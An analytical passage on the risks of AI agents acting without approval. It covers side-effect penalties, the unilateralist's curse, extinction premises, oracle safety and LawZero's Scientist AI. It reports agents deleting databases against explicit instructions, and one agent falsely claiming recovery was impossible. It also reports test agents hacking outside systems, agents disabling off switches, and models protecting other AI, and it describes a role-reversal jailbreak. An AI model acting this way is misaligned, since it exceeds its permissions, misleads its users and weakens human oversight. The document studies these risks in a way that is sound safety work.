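They rated 536 tools that agents can call and put 115 of them, about a fifth, in the most severe class. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools again with an AI's help. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. If the designers of a scale are this unsure of it, a company that lets an agent act alone on "reversible" tasks should check what assumptions are behind that label.

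### Relative reachability

A team at DeepMind tried to turn irreversibility into a number that a learning system could use in training. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from two examples. An agent crossing a room should walk round a vase even if breaking it would save a second, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the agent's reward instead:

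total reward = r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how much the agent has disrupted its surroundings, and β sets how much disruption matters. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the second saved by breaking the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

To define d, they first define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any course of action achieves

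N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99, a state 100 steps away has 0.37, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. A slow recovery therefore counts as a partial loss. If γ is 1, reachability depends only on whether the agent can get to the state at all.

*Relative reachability* compares the current state s with a baseline s′, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

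d = the average, over all states z, of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

The agent pays for every option that it closes and gets no credit for opening new ones.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each intact or broken, which makes eight possible states. With γ at 1 and all three vases intact, the agent can reach all eight by breaking any combination of vases. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable states, so the penalty is (8 − 4)/8, or 0.5. Breaking two raises it to 0.75, and breaking all three raises it to 0.875. A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It gives the full penalty of 1 whether one, two or three vases are broken, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the others.

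Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference in a small simulated grid, where an agent had to push a box out of its way. Agents trained with the simpler penalty took the shortest route, which left the box stuck in a corner. Agents trained with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

The vase example also shows a weakness in the penalty. Breaking the first vase adds a penalty of 0.5 and breaking the last adds only 0.125, because every state counts equally and the first breakage puts half of them out of reach. Most people would object more to losing the last vase, and far more if the vases were members of a dying species. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback, though the penalty would then depend on how good those weights are.

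The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. When the team used the starting state as the baseline, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it, which would have been irreversible. When they used the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, another agent rescued a vase from a belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase was broken in the baseline. They settled on comparing each step with doing nothing for that one step.

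### Where the measure strains

That choice makes delayed harm easy to miss. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact after that step. By the time it falls, the fall would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues address this by projecting both versions of the world forward and comparing the futures. In their experiments, the agent had a perfect model of what would follow from doing nothing, which nobody has for a city or an economy.

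Steps that people could undo individually can also add up to something they cannot undo. Suppose an agent moves a company's backups onto the main server to save money, a change anybody could easily reverse. The next day, it wipes the main server for the yearly reinstallation, which is harmless as long as the backups are somewhere else. A fixed list of reversible actions would permit both steps. Relative reachability penalises the second because it evaluates that step from the server's actual state.

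Overfishing is harder to detect. The fish recover from any one day's catch within a year, but after enough such days too few are left to breed. With γ at 1, there is no penalty until the day that makes recovery impossible, and nobody may know which day that is. With γ below 1, each catch has a small penalty because it delays full recovery, which gives at least some warning.

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so relative reachability attaches no penalty to spilling coffee in the car. In the quarantine case, inaction may irreversibly let the disease reach a second city. Relative reachability gives inaction a penalty of zero by construction, so the task reward r must account for any resulting deaths. If β is too high, the agent will let the outbreak spread. Waiting can still be worthwhile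 when it brings information that would change the decision, but relative reachability does not include that value either.

Another experiment tested whether agents would disable their own off switch. Some agents penalized only for losing options did so, presumably because an agent has more options if it stays on. Agents penalized for gaining options as well as losing them left the switch alone, but such a penalty also discourages changes that people want. A penalty on irreversible effects therefore doesn't guarantee that people can still stop the agent.

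### Why trying again does not help

Programmers tolerate mistakes in ordinary software partly because a program can try again. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* gives formulas for tasks where a failed attempt may end the matter. At each stage, an attempt makes progress with probability p and causes *goal loss*, after which the goal is out of reach, with probability π. Otherwise nothing happens and the system tries again. Sooner or later the stage ends in progress or in loss, so

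chance of passing the stage = p / (p + π)

If each attempt at a stage has a 30 per cent chance of success (p) and a 1 per cent chance of goal loss (π), the system has a 96.8 per cent chance of passing the stage. For a task with twenty such stages, the chance of finishing falls to about 52 per cent. Without the risk of goal loss, the system would always finish eventually, after 67 attempts on average. Allowing more attempts does not raise the 52 per cent, because each attempt also risks goal loss. A more competent system, with p doubled to 60 per cent and the same π, needs fewer attempts and finishes the task 72 per cent of the time.

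Some tasks have a ceiling that no amount of computing can raise. If every route to the goal passes through m dangerous points, and the chance of goal loss at each is at least q, then

chance of success ≤ (1 − q)^m

Seventy such points at 1 per cent each limit the chance of avoiding loss to just below one half. Over an unlimited time, a constant risk per step makes loss certain. Avoiding it forever is possible only if the risks shrink so fast that their sum stays finite. For example, if a risk of 1 per cent halves every year, the total stays below 2 per cent. These results treat the risks as given, but an operator may learn from a near miss and reduce π if the near miss happens before the loss.

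### Unilateral action and the unilateralist's curse

An action is *unilateral* if one party takes it on its own judgement and no other party can veto it beforehand. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia for hunting and "a touch of home". Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. It is physically possible for Australians to catch every one of them, but it has been too expensive to do.

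*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the rabbits to illustrate a general problem. When several well-meaning parties can each take a step that affects everybody, the party with the most optimistic estimate of its value decides whether it happens. Even if the estimates are right on average, somebody will take such steps too often.

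In their model, each of N judges estimates the value of an act with a random error. If the act is harmful and each judge has a probability p of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five independent judges each act with probability p = 10 per cent, the probability that all five refrain is 0.9^5, or 0.59, so the chance that at least one acts is 41 per cent. With twenty judges it is 88 per cent, even though each judge is still only 10 per cent likely to act.

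If a majority of the five must approve instead, the harmful act goes ahead less than 1 per cent of the time, and if all five must approve, once in 100,000 times. But requiring unanimity gives each judge a veto, which can block a beneficial act. If each judge has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting such an act, it is blocked 41 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same problem in reverse.

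Judges who cannot hold a vote can each require a higher estimate of an action's value before going ahead. In one worked case, a sole judge should act on any estimate above zero. With two judges, each should wait for an estimate of 0.54 standard deviations of the error, and with four, an estimate of 1. Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a *principle of conformity*, under which each party should become reluctant enough to act alone that the group's bias disappears.

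Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, is an awkward case for the principle, because most of the people with access to those documents would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that a vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. The first reply is plausible but hard to check. The second concedes too much, because anyone who wants to act could then choose who votes. A stronger point in their favor is that the curse is milder for reversible acts, where an error mainly wastes the effort of undoing it. A society could give people like Ellsberg wide freedom to act alone and still insist on a veto over acts that might kill everybody.

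### Judges that share their errors

The 41 per cent figure assumes independent errors, but five copies of one AI model that read the same data will tend to make the same mistake. If their errors are identical, either all five approve the harmful act or none does, so the chance that any of them acts drops to 10 per cent. This weakens the curse, but it also makes voting useless, because a vote would still approve the harmful act 10 per cent of the time.

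Models from different companies share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The real gap may be smaller, because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction and the human figures come from an earlier study.

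Legal questions show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Better models may not solve this problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

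To see how much this matters, suppose that five judges all share a single judgement with probability 0.77 and otherwise judge independently. Any two of their judgements then have a correlation of 0.77, and each judge still has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving.

| Who must approve the harmful act | Independent judges | Correlation of 0.77 | Identical judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one judge | 41% | 17% | 10% |
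| At least three of five | 0.9% | 7.9% | 10% |
| All five | 0.001% | 7.7% | 10% |

Errors in approving actions may be less correlated than errors in forecasting. But if the correlation is similar, asking five models for approval instead of one removes less than a quarter of the risk.

The table also leaves out scale. A person who misjudges one quarantine closes one district, but if two hundred cities run the same model on the same faulty feed, all of them may close a district in the same hour, when none has spare ambulances to lend to the others. Copies of a model can also decide differently, because they receive different data and language models choose their words partly at random. Their decisions are then partly independent, so a company that runs a model thousands of times a day moves back towards the situation in the table's first column.

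### From autonomous action to extinction

The argument that an agent could cause human extinction needs four premises:

1. An AI system that acts without approval pursues a harmful aim, or makes a harmful error in pursuing a good one.
2. The system is capable enough to kill everybody, or to deprive people permanently of control over their future.
3. Nobody vetoes or stops the action in time.
4. Nobody can afterwards restore what people have lost.

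If all four are true of some system, an existential catastrophe follows.

The first premise is easy to accept for errors and harder to accept for aims. But most errors come to an end. A program that deletes the wrong folder does not go on to look for others, and killing everybody would take a long series of steps that a random mistake is unlikely to produce. This is a good reason not to fear pure accident, but it does not apply to a system with a goal, which can direct many steps toward the same result. Even a system pursuing an ordinary task can do harm as a by-product if it uses forbidden means.

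Sceptics can answer the second premise by saying that people are extremely hard to wipe out. They live on every continent, on remote islands and in submarines, and past plagues and wars have always left survivors. To do this, an AI system would need factories, materials and experiments, and some experiments take years however clever the experimenter is. For present systems, this objection alone seems to me decisive.

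It is weaker for future systems, because nobody can confidently say what the limits of their abilities will be. The second half of the premise can also be true without anyone dying.

A project on that scale would also take time and leave traces, giving governments and companies many chances to cut off the system's computers or money. That makes the third premise doubtful for any slow catastrophe. Still, these chances help only if people notice the problem, agree on what it is and act in time. A system that met the second premise might also be able to hide its work.

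The fourth premise is true by definition for extinction, because nobody would be left to restore anything. It is disputable for a loss of control. Humans might regain control, since no regime has lasted forever and machines need electricity, spare parts and repairs. But past regimes fell partly because rulers died and needed the cooperation of their subjects, and an AI system might have neither limit. Neither side has much evidence, because this has never happened.

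The probability of the conclusion is the product of the four premises' probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. Suppose somebody considers each premise alone and gives it a probability of 10 per cent. The product is then 1 in 10,000. But a system that met the first two premises would probably be hard to stop, and the damage hard to repair. If the third and fourth premises each have a probability of 50 per cent in that case, the product is 1 in 400, 25 times higher. Building an adviser instead of an agent mainly lowers the probability of the third premise.

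### What agents have done without approval

Knight Capital's faulty trading software had no goal. The case supports the part of the first premise about errors, and it also shows that a firm can fail to stop its own software while losses mount. Outside investors rescued the firm within days, and the damage to others was small.

Many of the later incidents involve lost data. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building a product with Replit's coding agent. He had frozen all changes and told the agent eleven times not to make any. According to *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, the agent erased his live database anyway, destroying more than 1,200 records, because it had concluded that rebuilding the tables was the cleanest fix. Lemkin soon reported that he had recovered the data by restoring an earlier version of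 the database, which the agent had told him was impossible. The agent's mistake about reversibility did no lasting harm, but it is more dangerous for an agent to treat a permanent deletion as reversible.

In several other cases, the outcome depended on backups. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted a year of law professor William Baude's lecture notes, which he recovered from Dropbox. The article also describes an agent that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds, before anyone could object.

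Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test system in July 2026 and wiped its database. Backups restored only part of the data. A Swedish television production lost the finished edit of a whole season when its backup failed, though the raw footage survived. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* notes that the agent's role is in dispute and that the broadcaster blamed human factors. In most of these cases people recovered because a copy existed that the deletion had not touched, but there would be no such copy to restore if an action destroyed humanity.

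In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet during its cybersecurity tests. The institute ran the tests 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 such actions, some aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

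If every run had the same 8 per cent risk, ten runs would have a 57 per cent chance of at least one such action. This calculation applies the unilateralist's formula to repeated runs. The true risk clearly varied between models, so the figure is only a rough guide.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get its code into a real software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, according to Scientific American, and the institute found no evidence of harm to anybody. The agents did not escape from anything, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. The institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, leaves open whether the model recognised that its targets were real.

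The case therefore counts against the third premise in one respect, because a person with a veto used it. But the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, and the institute claims only to have contained it within about an hour of its discovery. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that similar attempts that month sometimes succeeded, with models in tests compromising other organisations' systems.

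The breach of Hugging Face earlier in July did more damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure during internal tests. About 700 agents took part and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. By late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, and some had to clean up altered web pages.

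The agents appear to have been pursuing only a good result on their test. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This fits the less dramatic form of the first premise, in which an agent pursues an ordinary task by forbidden means. It is not evidence that the agents aimed to harm people. The number 700 does not represent 700 independent decisions, because the agents worked together.

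The incident is more worrying on the third premise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on the company's technical account, that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also analysed the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to a later Fortune article (2026), so their work is little help in judging the earlier weeks.

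The incident provides much less evidence about the second premise. Breaking into computers requires far less capability than killing everybody, and the harm from a hundred small breaches would not add up to anything close to extinction. The lack of a larger disaster is also weak reassurance, because a system capable of causing one may not exist yet. Hugging Face survived to investigate the attack and repair its machines, and the fourth premise rules out that kind of recovery.

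## Whether a system that only answers questions is safe

The agents that broke into Hugging Face could run commands. If the same models had only been able to answer questions, a person would have had to read each command and type it in, and somebody would probably have asked why a test required breaking into another company. Defenders of oracles generalise from cases like this and claim that a system with no power to act cannot cause a catastrophe that people did not choose.

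An oracle is safe only if the people who read its advice understand what will follow from it well enough to refuse it when it is bad. An oracle cannot close a district or release a virus, so a person always chooses the action. But people often choose an action without choosing its outcome, as when a patient takes a tablet from a mislabelled bottle. Critics doubt that oracles are safe because answers can change the world they describe, the best plan for a goal may be dangerous, malicious people can use good advice, and training may produce goals in a system that was meant to have none.

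### Answers that make themselves true

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. His best-known example was a sound bank that fails because of a rumour. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it cannot repay everybody on the same day. Once enough depositors expect it to fail, each is better off withdrawing early, and the withdrawals make it fail.

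Suppose a regulator asks an oracle how likely a bank is to fail this month and publishes the answer. If the oracle answers 2 per cent, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 2 per cent. If it answers 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 99 per cent. Either answer would be accurate once published, so honesty alone does not determine which one the oracle gives.

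Training may settle it badly. A common penalty for forecasts is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. For an accurate forecast p, the average penalty is

p × (1 − p)

This comes to 0.0196 for the answer of 2 per cent and 0.0099 for the answer of 99 per cent. If developers score the oracle's answers against what happens after publication, training will favour the answer that destroys the bank, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a small risk. Any reward that depends on what readers do next gives a system some incentive to influence them, and experiments suggest that AI systems can be persuasive.

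The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to remove this incentive, which he called a *counterfactual oracle*. As Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe it, a random device occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everybody. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the hidden answer. The rest of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read what it said. In symbols,

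reward = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if the device hides the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Readers' reactions cannot affect the reward, because the oracle is rewarded only when its answer is hidden. In the bank example, the best answer is 2 per cent, the chance of failure if nobody publishes anything.

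As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one possible answer would get people to release the oracle, and that an oracle rewarded in the ordinary way would give that answer. Under the counterfactual scheme, that answer earns no reward. This protection depends on the automatic scorer being impossible to manipulate, and on training having produced a system that pursues only its reward.

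Another drawback of the scheme is that its answers predict what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 with no published prediction made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The only correct published prediction for that company was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

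People sometimes need a prediction of what would happen if nobody read the answer. A health department deciding whether to act, for example, needs to know how many people will fall ill if it does nothing. But such a prediction does not tell an investor what next year's profit will actually be. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects on these grounds that anyone who asks a question and reads the answer already knows that the counterfactual premise is false.

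The design has other drawbacks. The automatic scorer can judge only questions with a precisely specified, measurable answer. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment whenever the device hides the answer. When an answer is hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's answer would then describe a world influenced by the second. The oracle also learns only from hidden answers, so if the device hides one in a hundred, learning from 1,000 answers takes 100,000 questions. During an outbreak, each hidden answer would also leave a city without its forecast.

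Heitzig would still let readers' reactions to an answer affect the outcome, but would remove the oracle's choice of which answer to give. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also see the answer. Either 10 per cent or 90 per cent would come true if the oracle announced it, so by picking a figure the oracle would be choosing her company's chance of success. Heitzig's rule makes it report a set of values instead. The set starts with the value that would come true if the oracle said nothing. The oracle then adds any value that would come true if people acted on any part of the set so far, and repeats this until no new values appear.

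For the fictional company, this rule gives a range from 6 to 10.5, provided that a higher forecast always leads to a higher profit. For the bank, it gives 2 per cent, since announcing 2 per cent leaves the figure unchanged. Heitzig also offers a more even-handed version that includes every self-fulfilling answer. For the bank, that could mean publishing a range of 2 to 99 per cent, which might itself start the run. Neither version leaves the oracle any choice over its answer, but someone still has to choose which version it uses.

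### When the best plan is dangerous

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong argues that a planning tool will tend to recommend turning itself into an agent. A person asks the tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources she controls, such as money, energy and influence. The tool is one of those resources, and it may be the most capable. For almost any goal, a very good plan is therefore to make the tool an agent that pursues that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. The plan might not make this explicit. It might involve copying the software into another design, or be so complicated that creating an agent looks like a side effect.

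The argument requires only a search that ranks plans by how well they reach the goal, not a system that literally wants anything. Some readers of the post replied that tools are passive, and that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would have no reason to create an agent that carries on. Another participant pointed out that a tool could suggest a plan and stop even if the plan was "make me an agent".

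Armstrong's argument is fairly strong for systems that search all possible plans, but weak for the narrow tools that people mostly had when he wrote it. One sceptic observed that when a user asks for directions to Tunbridge Wells, Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu. Google Maps searches only routes, and no route includes giving it control of the car. A general planner can also consider plans that give it control.

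Having someone read the plan protects against obvious dangers, since the reader can easily refuse a plan that requires control of the road barriers. A plan is harder to refuse when its danger is hard to see, and a thorough search makes such plans more likely to reach the reader. Suppose one plan in a million has a flaw that inflates its score and that no reader would notice. If a committee compares 100 plans, the chance that any of them has such a flaw is about 1 in 10,000. If a program compares ten million, about ten will have one, and their inflated scores will tend to put them at the top. Karnofsky's suggestion that a tool should also display the runners-up does not help much here, because several of them would have the same kind of flaw.

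People can avoid the problem by writing the plans themselves and asking the oracle only to predict the results of each. They would then lose the oracle's inventiveness, which might be most of its value in designing a new vaccine. They could also let the oracle search for a plan and then ask it direct questions about the one it selects, such as whether the plan would give any software new powers. That works if the oracle answers truthfully, but a system with goals of its own might not.

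### Good advice for the wrong person

Even a perfectly honest oracle can help someone who wants to do harm. This does not strictly refute the claim, since a person chose the harm. But the risk still matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to build an oracle, because the victims had no say in that choice.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) open *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* with a small example. They told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, and it refused. When they said instead that a coworker might be planning this against them and asked what to expect, it listed the strategies, so a malicious user could get them just by posing as the target.

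To find out whether cleverer advice could avoid this, they describe a game between a defender and an attacker. A treasure lies in one of two places, with equal probability, and each player searches one place. A player who finds it alone gets all of it, and otherwise each gets half. With no advice, each player's average share is 1/2. If an oracle tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always goes to the right place. The attacker guesses right half the time, so her average share is

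1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

If the oracle tells both players where the treasure is, they both go there and split it, and the defender is back at 1/2. An oracle therefore doesn't help her if it can't identify who is asking and has to give everyone the same answer.

Withholding some information can restore the benefit. Another of their games has four equally likely situations. The defender's move alone decides the result in two of them, and the attacker's move alone decides it in the other two. If the oracle always announces the situation, each side wins the ones it controls, so the defender averages 1/2. If it announces only the situations the defender controls, she wins all of those and half of the rest, again averaging 3/4. A software company does something similar when it tells all its customers to install an update without explaining the flaw it repairs.

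Attackers can often work out the flaw from the update, however. Mattsson and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. In a large class of games where one side's gain is the other's loss, anybody who has the defender's best strategy can compute the attacker's best strategy with relatively little effort, even if computing it from scratch would be too hard. (The result matters only if some problems really are harder than others in a way that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.)

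An oracle can also reveal information by staying silent. In another example, an oracle publicly proves that a strong defender is strong, which deters attack. Attackers then infer that a defender is weak if the oracle says nothing about it. Although the oracle is trying to help, the defender's average payoff is −3.5 with the oracle and 2 without it.

Most of what people would ask an oracle is unlike these games. A better battery design, for example, benefits nearly everyone, and few of its users are competing with one another. When a question does involve a contest, developers can screen customers or have the system ask questions that a real defender could answer, though a patient attacker may learn to answer them too. The risk of misuse is a reason to control who can ask, but it is no reason to prefer agents, because an agent for hire also does the work and is at least as easy to misuse.

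### Goals that nobody intended

The discussion so far has assumed that the oracle has no aims apart from its task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that developers can rely on this. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everybody. Training reinforces whatever succeeds, they argue, and a system succeeds on hard problems by holding to a goal, noticing obstacles and finding ways round them. A system that does this well behaves as though it wants things, whatever is happening inside it, and its developers cannot choose what it ends up wanting. By this reasoning, a system trained until it can design a vaccine has become very good at getting past obstacles, and it would treat a reader who might reject the design as another obstacle.

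A system that steers a calculation toward a goal may not also try to steer people. A chess engine searches intensively for a way to win but does not try to distract its opponent, because nothing in its training involved opponents who could be distracted. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people deceive and persuade each other, so it is more plausible that a general question-answerer would try to steer people than that a chess engine would.

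Ordinary training gives two further reasons for concern. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) points out that developers first train language models to imitate human writing and then reward the answers that users approve of. A model that imitates human writing may also pick up human drives, and rewarding approval encourages flattery. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain some behaviour that serves no goal the user set, such as models breaking safety rules to protect other AI systems. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because developers seldom train a comparable model on text that doesn't reflect human drives.

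### How Scientist AI separates facts from claims

LawZero's own answer is to change the training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the case for LawZero's question-answering system, Scientist AI. At its centre is a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements. It starts from a *prior*, a set of initial probabilities for every possible explanation of the world that favours simple ones, and shifts them toward the explanations that best fit a fixed collection of data. If P₀ is the prior and D the data, the ideal answer to the question of how likely y is, given x, is

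P₀(y | x, D)

Statisticians call this the *Bayesian posterior*. Training moves the predictor towards it, and the training error is zero only when the predictor matches it on every question.

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so it learns what people would say. LawZero wants its predictor to learn what is true, so its method starts with people recording each piece of data as either a fact, such as a direct measurement or a proved theorem, or a report that somebody said something, with the speaker and date attached. For example, the claim that the Earth accelerates upwards enters the data as a statement by the Flat Earth Society. The predictor then has to explain why the society said it, and must consider the possibility that the claim is true. That explanation gets a very low probability because it fits badly with nearly everything else in the data.

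This would help with the laboratory that uploaded last year's test file. A predictor given the statement "the laboratory reported forty infections" can consider both an outbreak and a clerical error as explanations. But if the software that prepares the data records the upload as a direct measurement, the predictor will treat the infections as fact. Sorting the data correctly is therefore important, but Bengio and colleagues specify only what the sorting has to achieve and don't provide a program that does it. They also give up the convenience of starting from an existing language model, because it might already have absorbed human drives.

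### Training without regard to consequences

The second part of the design is *consequence-invariant training*, which never rewards, ranks or selects a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of answers, including its own, but isn't rewarded for causing them. Engineers may add later events to the data for a future training run as ordinary observations. They may not release three versions and keep the one whose users did best, though a company might be tempted to.

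Bengio and colleagues express the idea as a symmetry. In their example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of moving up is whatever the predictor announces, provided it is between 25 and 75 per cent. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so a predictor judged only on accuracy can choose among them to influence the number. It could bring the number to 10 and keep it close to 10 by announcing 75 per cent whenever the number was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above.

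Nothing in the past data distinguishes up from down, so a predictor with no stake in the outcome should treat them as mirror images. If it gives a 75 per cent chance of moving up from 5, it must give a 75 per cent chance of moving down from −5, and at 0 it must give 50 per cent. These forecasts cannot bring the number to 10 from every starting point, because they push it just as strongly towards −10. They could still hold it near 0, which is its own mirror image, a gap that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They require the training process to be symmetric, but not every half-trained predictor, since its errors will be lopsided. They also concede that this symmetry is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

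Self-fulfilling forecasts are still a problem, since more than one answer to the bank question is consistent. In Scientist AI, separate software chooses between them using rules that people have written and audited. One such rule is to choose the answer with the lowest predicted harm, which would mean publishing 2 per cent. Heitzig offers his own rule as a replacement for this step, to avoid any judgement. For a bank, most people would probably prefer the judgement if they could read the rule behind it.

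### The safety bound

Training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident, even with no reward for steering. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the chance of this. They suppose that a filter withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would raise the odds of some specified harm too much. A predictor is *dangerous* if, even with the filter in place, it raises the odds of that harm by more than a set amount over giving no answers. This can happen only if the predictor underestimates the danger, usually many times over.

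They then sort all possible predictors into bands with a similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, when the predictor's settings are random. C is the most by which training multiplies that share within a band. The theorem is

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training makes dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, but it is hard to show that the starting share and the increase from training are both small.

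To illustrate R, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to gradually harm 100 people, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If each error has a 1 per cent chance and the errors are independent, the chance that the predictor makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). Bengio and colleagues call the numbers illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

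The number is so tiny because the errors are assumed to be independent, but errors often share a cause. A predictor that generally underrates slow psychological harm may make all 10,000 errors because of that one flaw. If one predictor in a thousand had the flaw, and it was enough to let the harm through, R would be at least one in a thousand. They allow for something like this in their appendix, where they note that the estimate of rarity can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors commonly vary. For C, they argue that training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so any concentration of dangerous predictors would be accidental. This is a fair reason to expect C to be modest, but not an estimate of its value. Nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find any would not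 prove it.

The theorem also measures harm by the ideal predictor's beliefs rather than by what is true. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, an honest predictor may recommend it. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes, along with deliberate misuse, manipulated questions, interactions between several predictors, and the safety of any agent built on the predictor. They must also assume that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the filter over a series of answers, because many small permitted increases in risk could add up.

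The filter also treats saying nothing as the cautious choice, an assumption that matters especially for urgent decisions. During an outbreak, withholding a warning can lead to deaths, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. LawZero states in its announcement that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be right about the predictor's training, but a filter that withholds useful answers still causes harmful delays.

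Of the four objections, the theorem addresses the one about unintended goals. It gives reasonable grounds to think that a system trained this way would be less likely to scheme than one trained for approval, though the paper reports no experiment that tests this. The theorem does not cover misuse or bad plans that result from honest error. LawZero also expects people to use the predictor to vet agents' actions, where its honesty would matter just as much.

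### Critics of the line between agents and non-agents

Some critics doubt that tools and agents can be clearly distinguished. The objection about relabelling a grader of chess moves as a player also applies to Scientist AI. In the discussion of *Tools want to become agents*, one commenter suspected that the words "tool" and "agent" really describe the person using the system. Another asked what would have to change in a human brain, or in a roundworm, to make it clearly a tool. Genewein and colleagues describe Scientist AI as "less agentic", or even non-agentic, so the difference is at least partly one of degree.

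Some parts of the design are borderline agentic. One learned component chooses which hypotheses the predictor should consider. Bengio and colleagues also allow a learned component to choose which databases to search or which programs to run, as long as success means a more accurate answer. Such a component is goal-directed to some degree, because it selects actions for their outcomes, even if the outcome is only knowledge. It would be worrying if it ran expensive experiments on other people's property to make its answers more accurate.

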